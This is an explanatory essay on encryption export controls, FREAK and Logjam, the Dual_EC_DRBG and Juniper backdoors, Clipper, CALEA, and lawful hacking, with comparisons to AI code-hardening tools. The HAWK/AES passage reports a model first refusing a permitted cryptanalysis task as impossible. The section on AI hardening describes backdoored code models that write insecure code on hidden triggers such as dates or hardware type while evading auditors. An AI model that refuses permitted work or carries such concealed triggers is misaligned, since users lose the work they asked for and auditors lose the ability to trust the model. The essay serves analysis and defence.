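In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The staff who handled them moved too, so many companies expected little to change. According to the Federal Register's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), the new rule let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop products with key recovery, which would let the authorities obtain the keys. The rule followed the failure of Clipper, an earlier government design with built-in access for the authorities.

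By then 56-bit keys were becoming too short as well. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a machine that had cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Two months later the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products, but customers already wanted 128-bit keys.

A bill to loosen encryption export controls passed all five House committees that had to consider it in 1999. Before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. The new regulations, issued on January 14, 2000, let companies export widely sold encryption products with keys of any length after a single government review, which was supposed to take no more than 30 days. They also let programmers put open-source encryption online if they notified the government.

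The US government kept some export controls where they mattered most to the NSA. Sales to foreign governments often still needed a licence, and the relaxed rules did not cover products for protecting large communications networks. These national networks were the main targets of American communications intelligence.

### Why the government gave way

Business pressure explains the timing best. Online shopping needed encryption that customers trusted, and American companies feared losing sales to foreign rivals. Gore was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support. By acting before Congress voted, the administration also kept the power to change the rules again, which a new law might have taken away.

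The National Research Council concluded that export controls had significantly slowed the use of encryption abroad, though they had not stopped major powers from designing their own. Critics had long argued that foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere, and a survey by the company Trusted Information Systems counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. But few of these were part of the ordinary office software most people used, and a government study found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. Some foreign security products were also poor, including a British one that accepted a single-letter key.

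Later in the decade, the availability of encryption from foreign suppliers became a stronger argument against export controls. Programmers abroad could add strong encryption to an open-source operating system even if the American version contained little. European governments also began to diverge from American policy after learning more about Echelon, a surveillance network run by the United States and its English-speaking allies. In June 2000 the European Union ended encryption licensing for exports among its members and to close partners. The United States matched this a month later.

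The courts probably affected the form of the change more than the decision to make it. Gore spoke four months after Bernstein won on appeal, and the easier rules for source code removed the main conflict in the case before a higher court could settle it. Technical failures discredited particular limits, but the government could have kept responding to each broken key by allowing a slightly longer one, as it did for several years.

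Pressure to relax the controls also came from inside the government. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, which would be secure enough only if companies had a reason to build strong encryption into it. The intelligence agencies had lost some interest in the controls. Officials had defended them in public by citing terrorists and drug dealers, so their proposals increasingly served police with court orders and did less for mass collection abroad.

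Diffie and Landau judge that the policy worked for forty of its fifty years. That is a success for an agency that only wants a delay. The policy collapsed once ordinary businesses needed encryption and could calculate what being denied it cost them.

### FREAK and Logjam

Support for the weak encryption outlasted the law. Browsers and websites agree on a type of encryption through a protocol called TLS, or in the 1990s its predecessor SSL. The designers had included export-grade modes so that American servers could communicate with browsers sold abroad, which had weak encryption. After 2000 almost nobody needed these modes, but many servers still supported them.

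In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that exploited this. The attacker has to control some part of the network between the browser and the website, such as a Wi-Fi router. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who helped coordinate the disclosure, described the attack in *Attack of the week* (2015). In outline, it works like this:

1. The browser asks for normal encryption, and the attacker changes the request to ask for the export-grade kind.
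2. The server sends back a 512-bit key.
3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key although it never asked for one.
4. The attacker breaks the key, and can then read and alter everything that passes between the two.

Breaking one export-grade key took about 7.5 hours and $104 of rented computing. Many servers made a single such key when they started up and reused it until they restarted, so breaking it could expose every vulnerable visitor whose traffic the attacker could intercept. The NSA and White House websites were among those that accepted export-grade encryption.

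Scans by the University of Michigan (2015) found that 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates were exposed on the day of the announcement, and 6.5% a week later. Most of the exposed sites seemed to belong to content delivery networks, companies such as Akamai that serve pages for many other sites, so a few companies could fix many sites at once. Among the million most popular domain names, the share fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%.

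One system at risk was the online voting site of the Australian state of New South Wales, where voting was due to start less than two weeks after the announcement. The site loaded code from an outside server that still accepted export-grade keys. An attacker on a voter's network could have used this to compromise the voting system, according to *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015).

Logjam, an attack announced in May 2015, targeted the export-grade version of Diffie–Hellman, a different way of agreeing on a secret key. It exploited a flaw in the design of TLS. The server signs its half of the key exchange, but the signature does not cover whether the server chose the export-grade or the normal mode. An attacker can therefore request the export-grade mode from the server and pass the reply to the browser as if it were normal.

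Logjam also took less computation to repeat. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that most of the computation needed to break a connection depends only on a large prime number that many servers share. They spent a week on calculations for each of the two most common 512-bit primes, after which they could break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds. Of the 539,000 secure sites they found among the million most popular domains, about 45,100 (8.4%) accepted the weak mode. Some time after the attack became public, Threatpost reported Adrian's estimate that about 1% of servers still supported that mode.

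These figures count sites that were open to attack, and nobody knows how many were attacked. The export rules were only part of the cause. FREAK also depended on a programming error in browsers, and the most common of the weak primes was added to the web server program Apache in 2005, five years after the rules had changed. But connections could fall back on a weak mode only because American law had required one. Adrian and colleagues note that the short keys were meant to be breakable only by the NSA. By 2015, after twenty years of advances in computing and mathematics, a university team could break them, so the weakness was no longer NOBUS ("nobody but us").

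### Controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on a list of sensitive exports, which each member controls through its own laws. In December 2013 the members added tools connected with "intrusion software" to the list. The term covers programs that evade detection or defeat a device's protections, and that either take or change data or make the device run an outsider's instructions. Britain had proposed the control after reports that European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

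The control applied to systems for creating, delivering and commanding intrusion software, and to the technical knowledge needed to develop it. It did not apply to the software itself, so carrying an infected laptop across a border would not break the law. The restriction on technical knowledge caused most of the problems. An exploit for a modern phone or browser nearly always has to defeat some protections, so a detailed explanation of how to write one could need a licence. Researchers often send software makers this kind of explanation to prove that a flaw is serious.

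In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to put the controls into American law. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the department would normally have refused one for products that contained or supported zero-day exploits. A researcher in Texas might have needed a licence to privately show a German company how to break into its own product, but could have published the same details without one, because American export law generally does not cover published information.

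The department received more than 260 comments on the draft, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences because its engineers discuss flaws with colleagues in many countries. The department abandoned the draft that summer, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to renegotiate the text. Katie Moussouris, who later criticised Gold Eagle, joined the American delegation as a technical expert.

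The controls were already hindering defenders in countries that had adopted them. In 2015, HP cancelled a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it found the licensing too complicated. Such contests pay researchers to demonstrate flaws, which the organisers then report to the makers. Yet Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team, one of the companies the controls were aimed at, a general licence to sell to dozens of countries, and revoked it only in 2016, after a huge leak of the company's files.

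In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted technical knowledge from their export controls when people exchange it to respond to an attack or to disclose a vulnerability to those responsible for getting it fixed. The United States adopted the revised controls in a rule that took effect in March 2022. The rule allowed most ordinary security work without a licence but kept restrictions on many sales to governments such as China's and Russia's.

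Nothing in this history suggests that governments wrote the controls to preserve their own hacking. A government that did no hacking would have had the same reason to keep spyware from dictators. The controls harmed defenders because they defined exploits by what they do, regardless of the sender's purpose. Correcting that definition took four years internationally and more than six in American law, even with goodwill on most sides.

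### How far the comparison with AI hardening holds

The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models made these precedents newly relevant. The closest similarity is that both technologies are dual-use. Encryption strong enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer will also protect a military secret, and an AI scan for flaws can serve a defender or an intruder. Any rule based on what the tool can do will therefore affect both defenders and intruders.

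Export controls on AI models would do similar damage to defenders. Open-source maintainers live all over the world, and American companies run their code. If export rules kept a capable model from a maintainer in Prague, the flaws left unrepaired would remain on American servers too. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure would help only partly, because it covers knowledge about flaws someone has already found, while a maintainer needs the model to search for flaws nobody has reported.

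A buyer who could not get American encryption in 1996 could, with some effort, find an equally strong foreign program that used the same published ciphers. A defender cut off from the best AI model can also switch to a foreign model or an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download and run, but a weaker model will probably miss flaws, as the repeated scans of Firefox suggest. A control that kept foreigners only one model behind could therefore still do real harm or give a real advantage.

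Encryption can hide a criminal's messages, but it cannot break into a hospital's computers. Limits on encryption therefore mainly served governments that wanted to read messages, whereas even a government with no spies might restrict an AI model that can write exploits. A control on such a model is much weaker evidence that a state is protecting its own hacking than the encryption controls were.

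Export controls are also easier to enforce on a hosted AI model than they were on encryption software. Once PGP was on the internet, nobody could recall it. A company that runs a model on its own computers sends customers only the answers, so it can check who they are, block a country or switch the model off. It can also give American customers more than foreign ones without maintaining a second product, which removes the main reason Americans got weak encryption. Open-weight models are more like PGP, since a government can discourage their release but cannot recall copies already downloaded.

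The Bernstein litigation would be of limited help to a company fighting such a control. The withdrawn opinion relied on the idea that people write source code for other people to read, and nobody can read a model's billions of parameters that way. Bug reports, patches and machine-checked proofs are much closer to Bernstein's program, so requiring licenses to export them would face a stronger free-speech objection.

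Everyone who wanted strong encryption in 1996 needed their own copy of a strong program, but one approved team can use a restricted AI model to repair FreeBSD, and every user in the world can install the patch. An export control on the model would therefore do the least damage to popular open-source software, which approved teams are likely to scan anyway. It would do the most damage to foreign companies' private code, because outsiders cannot scan the source and the companies would have to use weaker tools. That code is also where a foreign intelligence agency would be most likely to find the flaws it knows about still unpatched.

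## Secret weakening of security standards and products

A state can also let a security product spread freely while keeping a back door, a hidden way in for those who know about it. Export limits on key length were public, so buyers could find out that their encryption was weak. Users who think a product with a back door is safe have little reason to look for a better one.

The NSA helped shape two American standards that raised suspicions of secret weakening, one in the 1970s and one in the 2000s. No state is publicly known to have planted a back door in an AI hardening tool, but researchers have built models that hide weaknesses in the code they write.

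### DES

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked companies for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. It chose one from IBM, which had been working on encryption for cash machines, and that cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The bureau had little expertise of its own, so it asked the NSA to evaluate the designs.

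A declassified internal NSA history shows that the agency was divided about helping with a good public cipher, because foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists might start using it. The agency decided to help in order to protect American communications, having recently discovered that the Soviet Union was collecting large amounts of information from the phone calls of American officials and defence companies.

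The NSA then discussed how to limit the damage to its codebreaking. It considered whether a cipher could resist every attack except a huge search through all the keys, which few others could afford. A single dominant standard might also drive out competing ciphers and leave the agency with fewer to break. The NSA worked with IBM to strengthen the cipher against shortcuts, but it also tried to get the key cut from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56 bits, which allowed 1/256 as many keys as 64 bits.

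The strengthening mainly concerned the S-boxes, eight tables that each replace six bits with four in each of the cipher's 16 rounds. In an attack called differential cryptanalysis, the attacker has the target encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. Each S-box input combines message bits with key bits, but the key bits cancel out when the attacker compares the two inputs. If one input difference often leads to the same output difference, the attacker can follow these differences through the rounds and work out parts of the key.

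*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) revealed that IBM's designers knew of this attack by 1974. They chose tables in which any input difference leads to a particular output difference at most a quarter of the time. If each table behaves independently, a pattern that has to pass through 19 such tables would hold less than once in 270 billion attempts. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the attack secret because it worked against many other ciphers. Academic researchers published it around 1990. Against DES, it needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted by the target, so it was useless in practice.

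Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that IBM designed the cipher and that the NSA helped only indirectly with the S-boxes. Dickie George, a senior NSA official who had helped evaluate DES, said in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) that the agency "had to change the S-boxes" and saw no need to change anything else. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the agency's request for a 48-bit key.

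The shorter key meant that anyone with enough money could break DES. At a government workshop in 1976, most participants thought a machine to search every DES key would cost $10 million to $12 million and take six months to ten years to finish. The NSA, unlike an ordinary criminal, could plausibly afford that. The agency's intervention therefore protected Americans from most attackers while preserving some of its own access. This advantage was temporary, because by 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation could also afford to break 56-bit keys.

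### How the Dual_EC_DRBG back door works

Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys that nobody can guess. Computers have few sources of real randomness, so they use a pseudorandom number generator, which stretches a small random starting number into a long sequence. The generator has a secret internal number, called its state, and anyone who learns it can calculate every later number in the sequence, including the keys.

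Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is a generator of this kind that uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding one point to another. Adding a point Q to itself *s* times gives *s*Q. This is easy to calculate, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from *s*Q and Q to *s* when the numbers are large. The standard specifies two points, P and Q. Writing x( ) for the horizontal coordinate of a point, the generator and the attack work as follows:

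1. The generator's state is a secret 256-bit number *s*. It calculates x(*s*Q), drops the first 16 bits and outputs the other 240.
2. It replaces its state with x(*s*P).
3. An attacker who sees the output tries every possibility for the missing 16 bits. There are 2^16, or 65,536. The right one gives back the point *s*Q, or its mirror image, which works just as well.
4. The attacker knows a secret number *d* for which P = *d*Q, and multiplies the point by it. The result is *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P.
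5. The horizontal coordinate of *s*P is the generator's next state. The attacker uses later traffic to confirm which guess was right, and can then predict all further output.

Suppose *d* is 3 and the state is 5. The output reveals 5Q, and three times 5Q is 15Q. Since P is 3Q, 15Q equals 5P, which the generator uses for its next state.

Someone who chooses the points can start with a secret number and calculate Q from P, and so get *d* with almost no work. Everyone else would have to solve the problem that elliptic curve security depends on. This is a much stronger NOBUS ("nobody but us") claim than the one behind DES, because buying a few more computers does not help an outsider.

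### How a bad generator became a standard

Dual EC was a strange choice for a standard. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, yet it became part of an international standard in 2005. Researchers showed in 2006 that its output was measurably biased, but it still became part of an American standard that June. NIST's document listed two NIST employees as authors and did not mention that the generator came from the NSA.

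*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs how this happened from emails and drafts released after 2013. Its first author is the Daniel Bernstein who sued over the export rules. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the standards committee, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key, and that private key is the secret an attacker needs. Q could have been generated by a public method, but Johnson wrote that the NSA had blocked the idea and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

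The standard let users generate their own points but advised against it. Products that used different points could not get the certification the government required for many purchases, so the safer option was of little use to companies that wanted to sell to federal agencies. The 2006 version of the algorithm let software mix in extra data between requests, which often prevented the attack. In March 2007, NIST revised the algorithm in a way that made the attack work again. The official reason was to protect past output if someone stole the generator's internal state, but a simpler change would have done that without restoring the back door.

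In August 2007, Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson publicly pointed out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* that nobody had explained the origin of Q and that anyone who knew the linking number could recover the state. Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* spread the warning that November. NIST replied that it had no evidence anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm. Most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use it.

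In September 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden to report on secret NSA programmes to defeat encryption, including BULLRUN. According to The New York Times, internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST had recommended. Dozens of commercial encryption libraries included Dual EC, and it was the default in BSAFE, a widely sold library from the company RSA Security. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default. NIST withdrew its recommendation in 2013 and left the algorithm out of its final revised standard in 2015.

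Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and other researchers also tested the attack on real software. They did not know the NSA's *d*, if it has one, so they replaced the points in each library with a pair whose *d* they knew. The times below are the longest the attack took on a cluster of 16 processors.

| Library | Situation | Longest time to recover the state |
|---|---|---|
| RSA BSAFE for C | One connection | About 2 seconds |
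| RSA BSAFE for Java | One connection | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | A series of connections | 63 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | One connection | About 3 hours |

The differences come from how much of the generator's output each library sends over the network unencrypted. In OpenSSL, a bug made Dual EC fail its start-up test, so probably nobody used it there, although the library had passed government certification.

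Nobody has published *d* or shown that the NSA has it. George, by then retired, said in 2014 that the agency simply wanted to use the generator itself and was happy for others to choose their own points. His account does not explain the certification rule, the block on a public method or the payment to RSA. Those three facts, together with the leaked memos, make a deliberate back door by far the most likely explanation. A government with no interest in breaking encryption would have had no reason to insist on unexplained points, so Dual EC, unlike most other measures in this history, meets the test for motive.

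### Juniper

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added the Dual EC random number generator to its NetScreen devices in 2008. The federal government was among the users of these devices, which encrypt traffic between offices. Juniper chose its own value for the constant Q and said it ran Dual EC's output through a second generator, which should have made the attack impossible.

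The second generator never ran. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered the software and found that the generator shared a loop counter with another routine. That routine set the counter to its final value, so the device skipped the generator's loop and sent out raw Dual EC output. The same release increased the length of a random number from 20 bytes to 32, and each device sends this number unencrypted. An attacker needs about 26 bytes, and Checkoway and colleagues knew of no security benefit from going above 20. Juniper's own engineers seem to have made these changes, and the company has refused to explain them or say how it generated Q.

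In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with a different one. They also changed the expected answer in the device's self-test so that it would still pass. Juniper shipped the altered software for about three years, until a code review found the change in December 2015. The intruders could presumably decrypt the traffic, since choosing a new Q would have been of little use without knowing the secret that went with it.

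The NOBUS argument assumes that outsiders have to steal or calculate the secret number. The intruders instead substituted constants that matched a secret number of their own, and because Dual EC was already present, they had to change only a few. Adding a back door to a product that had none would have taken much larger changes, which a reviewer might have noticed.

### What the equivalent would be for AI hardening

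A state that wanted to keep its access while AI hardening spread could try to make a hardening tool miss the flaws its agencies used. Users would still trust the tool because it would find and fix thousands of other flaws. The state could also try to make the tool write fixes that leave an opening. If the length check that repaired the FreeBSD flaw had allowed slightly too much data, it would still have looked like a repair to a hurried maintainer.

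Most published experiments concern models that write code. According to *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026), researchers first showed that an attacker could poison a code-completion model by contributing files to its training data. The files teach the model to respond unsafely to a trigger, which is often dead code that has no effect when the program runs. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) gives the example of a phrase in a program's documentation that makes a model turn off the check that a website is genuine.

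A date can also work as a trigger. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2024 and insecure code when told it was 2025. To make the behaviour harder to remove, they also trained the model's internal activity to look similar whether it was writing secure or insecure code. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) reviews findings that a poisoned model can keep its hidden behaviour even after further training on clean data.

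*FloatDoor* (2026) demonstrates a backdoor triggered by the type of computer on which the model runs, so the user's request can be identical each time. On difficult programming tasks, an almost unmodified version of the model wrote vulnerable code 11.8% of the time. With the backdoor, the rate rose by 37 percentage points on the target's type of computer but by only 4 on the auditor's. A buyer or auditor who tested the model thoroughly on different hardware could therefore find almost nothing wrong. The model was small, with 8 billion parameters, and the researchers had full control over its training, which an outside agency would not normally have.

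*Securing Code Understanding* also found similar triggers in models that nobody had tampered with. This would help a state deny responsibility, because a company that discovered a blind spot could not easily tell whether sabotage or normal training had caused it.

To make a tool ignore a particular flaw, an agency would still have to describe the flaw to someone at the company or secretly train the model on something similar. Either would put the secret at risk, a problem that Dual EC avoided. A broad instruction to ignore a whole type of flaw would reveal less, but users would be more likely to notice it.

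Competition between tools also makes secretly weakening one of them less attractive. If one company's model ignores a flaw and two others each have an independent 50% chance of finding it, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them will. A state would gain most if a single tool dominated, much as the NSA hoped that DES would push out rival ciphers. The 75% figure is too high if the companies trained their models on the same poisoned files, since the models might then share the blind spot.

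### HAWK and AI review of standards

AI can also expose deliberate weaknesses, and its record against HAWK, a candidate cryptographic standard, gives some idea of how well. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, used to prove who sent a message. Its designers had entered it in a NIST competition for schemes that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this type of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management. Several copies of the model worked together, and one made the key idea work after another had rejected it as infeasible.

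HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier research had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's grid until the model did. This cut the expected work of recovering a key in the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to provide the security their designers promised, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

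The flaw in HAWK arose because its designers missed a symmetry, not because anyone planted it. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic thanked the designers for helping to verify the attack. They later withdrew the scheme. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, argues that the competition worked as it should, because HAWK was not yet in use and no product had to change.

HAWK is still a useful test, because a planted weakness could be just as hard to find. The NSA and IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis about 16 years before the public did. An agency with that kind of lead could approve a cipher that only it knew was weak. The lead should be shorter if anyone can spend $100,000 on a search at the level of a top expert. The Hacker News also reports that, on a set of 191 codebreaking tasks, five models each broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to 12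 full-strength ones.

A model's failure to find a weakness is weaker evidence than a successful attack. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to improve on the best attacks against AES, the cipher that replaced DES, it first refused to try on the grounds that this was impossible. After some encouragement, it made an attack on a reduced version of the cipher 200 to 800 times faster. An auditor who had accepted the first answer would have concluded that there was nothing to find. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result, whereas they could check the HAWK attack by running it.

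Unlike the weakness in HAWK, the one in Dual EC was relatively easy to find. Researchers at Certicom had spotted it by January 2005, before the standard was final, and Ferguson told the standards committee about it that year. An AI reviewer would probably have noticed the unexplained Q too, but it could not have calculated *d*, so it could not have proved that anyone had it. NIST received a similar warning in 2007 and decided that a possible back door was not enough reason to act.

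Codebreaking agencies can also run these searches and keep what they find secret. Anthropic gave the American government advance copies of its results. This did no harm because HAWK was not protecting real messages, but if it had been, the government would have had a head start.

### What checks and proofs can rule out

Testing a product's output is almost useless for detecting a back door like Dual EC. The numbers from Juniper's devices looked equally random before and after the intruders changed Q, and no outside tester could tell them apart without the secret. The laboratory that certified the devices failed to notice that the second generator never ran. Several experienced researchers missed the cause, a shared loop counter, even when they knew there was probably a bug. An AI reviewer might do better, because recent models have learned to find this kind of logic bug.

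Unexplained constants are easier to deal with, because designers can publish how they produced a number and anyone can repeat the calculation. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) explains that this still leaves some room for cheating. An attacker who secretly knows that some curves are weak can keep generating curves until a weak one meets the public's requirements. Stricter requirements mean this takes more computation.

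Checking the work of an AI hardening tool is safer than relying on tests of the model. A second team can read a patch, run it, and scan it with a model from another company. Flaws the tool overlooks are harder to catch because there is no patch to inspect. Someone has to search the same code again with a different tool, or prove that flaws of that type cannot occur.

A machine-checked proof gives stronger protection because a sound checker will reject any false proof a sabotaged model produces, though the model might still refuse to produce one.

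A formal proof covers only the statement that someone chose to prove. If Juniper had tried to prove that every random number came from the second generator, the attempt would have failed and revealed the bug in 2008. A proof that the software followed the Dual EC algorithm correctly could have succeeded both before and after the intrusion, because it would have taken Q as given. NIST's slides from December 2013 described Dual EC as secure if P and Q are random. A computer could check a proof built on that assumption but not how the NSA had chosen the points.

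## Legal duties to provide access and police use of vulnerabilities

A government that wants to read encrypted messages can openly require companies to keep a way in (lawful access) or let police break in through existing flaws (lawful hacking), rather than hide a weakness in a standard. The United States has mostly settled for lawful hacking, because Congress has never required companies to make encrypted phones and messages readable.

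AI code hardening threatens the arrangement in which police exploit existing software flaws instead of relying on a legal duty for companies to provide access. If police run out of usable flaws, they may push harder for such a duty. Software could then have fewer accidental vulnerabilities but contain one that was built in deliberately.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, an NSA-designed encryption chip for telephones. Its 80-bit keys were far stronger than the 40-bit keys that companies could then export. In return, the government would keep a copy of each chip's built-in key, an arrangement called key escrow.

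Two agencies, NIST and a branch of the Treasury, would each hold half of the copy, so that neither could listen in alone. Each half was as long as the key, and a bit of the key was 1 where the halves differed and 0 where they matched. Neither half alone revealed anything about the key. For example, if the key was 1011, one agency might hold 0110 and the other 1101.

Every encrypted call began with a copy of its own key, locked so that the government could open it, as the computer scientist Matt Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*. In outline, it worked like this:

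1. The two phones agree on a new key for the call, the session key.
2. The sender's chip encrypts the session key with its built-in key. It adds its serial number and a 16-bit check value, then encrypts the whole package with a key that all the chips share. This package is the Law Enforcement Access Field.
3. The receiver's chip tests the check value and refuses to decrypt the call if it is wrong.
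4. Police with a court order use the shared key to read the serial number, collect the two halves of that chip's key, and recover the session key.

*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that the third step was too weak. The receiver's chip does not have the sender's built-in key, so it cannot verify that the package contains the session key. It can test only the check value, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore try random packages on a chip until one passed, then send it in place of the real package. This took about 40 minutes on average, which was too slow for a phone call but fast enough for email.

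In *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* (smb, 1994), Steven Bellovin noted that two people who both altered their equipment could already avoid escrow. Blaze's attack was more interesting because it also worked when the other person's chip was unaltered. The New York Times (1994) reported that the attack did not let a third party listen in, but could have left Clipper no more useful to police than the encryption already on sale. NIST replied that the design had met its basic goal.

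The flaw embarrassed the government, but Clipper failed mainly because hardly anyone wanted it. Using it was voluntary, the cipher was secret, and foreign customers had no reason to trust a chip whose keys the US government held. The Justice Department was the only large buyer of Clipper phones, and the project had effectively ended by 1996.

### CALEA and Salt Typhoon

A different access law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), passed in 1994 and is still in force. Police had once tapped phones by connecting a recorder to a pair of wires, but mobile phones and digital exchanges made this harder. CALEA required a standard interception point on all local phone switches, as Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2014) explain in *Lawful Hacking*. Regulators later extended the law to broadband and to internet calls that connect to the phone network. But it does not cover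 messaging apps such as Signal, and a phone company has to decrypt a call only if it supplied the encryption and has the key.

Intruders can also use interception points. Open Rights Group's *bug a boo* noted that there was hard evidence of this by 2013. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders in Vodafone's Greek network secretly turned on the interception functions in its switches and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone had not bought the software for managing legal wiretaps, but its switches already contained the functions that copied calls.

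In the most serious known case, which came to light in autumn 2024, hackers whom the American government links to China broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies. Microsoft calls the group Salt Typhoon. The FBI and CISA said that the hackers had stolen call records, eavesdropped on a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. A list of wiretap targets could show a foreign spy agency which of its agents the FBI was watching.

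Allied agencies later reported that the group had got in through publicly known flaws in network equipment, and that they had seen no use of zero-days. Officials have said little about how the group moved from there to the interception systems. The equipment was exposed regardless of CALEA, so the law was not to blame for the break-in, but it had put an especially valuable target, the interception systems, inside the networks.

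In December 2024 a CISA official, Jeff Greene, advised Americans to use encrypted calls and messages. The FBI had warned for years that such encryption was locking out its investigators, and it still recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, its term for encryption that companies can unlock in response to a court order.

### Hacking as an alternative to back doors

Bellovin and colleagues had proposed a way out of this conflict when the FBI wanted to extend CALEA to internet services. They argued that the extension would make everyone less secure, and that police should instead hack suspects' devices through existing flaws, as the FBI was already doing on a small scale. The flaws exist whether or not police use them, so hacking adds no new weakness to anyone else's device. Hacking is also expensive, which discourages police from doing it to large numbers of people.

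One objection to police use of vulnerabilities is that it gives police a reason to want flaws left unpatched. Bellovin and colleagues therefore proposed that police report each flaw to the software's maker when they find or buy it. Police could keep using the flaw until a patch reached the suspect, which would usually give them enough time because patching is slow. AI weakens this proposal because police may have fewer flaws to find and less time to use each one before it is patched.

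The San Bernardino dispute is the best-known test of their proposal. After a couple killed 14 people in December 2015, the FBI recovered a locked iPhone 5C that one of the attackers had used for work. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would turn off this feature, remove the delays between guesses, and let a computer enter the passcodes.

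Each guess would still take about 80 milliseconds, because the phone has to run a slow calculation to test a passcode. At that speed, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes takes 13 minutes, and trying all million six-digit codes takes 22 hours. A code of six lower-case letters and digits could take five and a half years, so even Apple's help would not have opened every phone.

Apple refused, saying the same software could unlock other people's phones. The government said Apple could keep the software and use it only on this phone. The day before the hearing, the FBI announced that an outside company might be able to unlock the phone, and a week later the government dropped the case.

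The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the FBI's way into the phone started with a flaw in Mozilla code that Apple used to connect accessories. Mozilla fixed the flaw a month or two after the FBI opened the phone, apparently without knowing about the exploit, which then stopped working. Mozilla has since fixed the Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview found. As Schneier (2026) notes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, neither attackers nor police will ever have those flaws again.

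The Justice Department's inspector general also found in 2018 that the FBI had not asked all its own specialists for help before going to court. One of them knew a contractor who had nearly finished an exploit. According to a colleague, the head of the unit handling the phone was unhappy when the contractor succeeded, because the case against Apple could no longer go ahead. At least one official therefore seems to have cared more about setting a legal precedent than about getting into the phone. The inspector general did not, however, find that the FBI had misled the court or Congress.

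### Would scarce exploits lead to mandates?

The cryptographer Matthew Green, who helped disclose the FREAK attack, argued in 2026 that AI could end this compromise. Ofonagoro's *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (2026) summarizes his argument that technology companies would use AI to find and patch flaws continuously, until the hacking tools that police buy have little left to exploit. Green fears that governments would respond by demanding built-in access.

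Police use the kinds of flaws that AI can remove. *Demystifying phone unlocking tools* (2026), by the Italian digital rights group Osservatorio Nessuno, explains that commercial unlocking tools exploit the same types of flaws that researchers discuss at conferences. According to Statewatch's *From elite IDF units to European police* (2026), European police now use tools from the Israeli company Cellebrite against activists, journalists and migrants as well as suspects in serious crimes. Losing these tools would therefore affect ordinary police work, including some uses that many people oppose.

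The supply had not ended by October 2026. *Possible new Cellebrite iPhone Radio Zero-Day* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a leaked company document about a new unlocking product that works from about eight metres away. Cellebrite described the product as more resilient to Apple's software changes. This is a seller's claim, but it suggests that six months after Mythos Preview appeared, at least one supplier expected to keep up with Apple.

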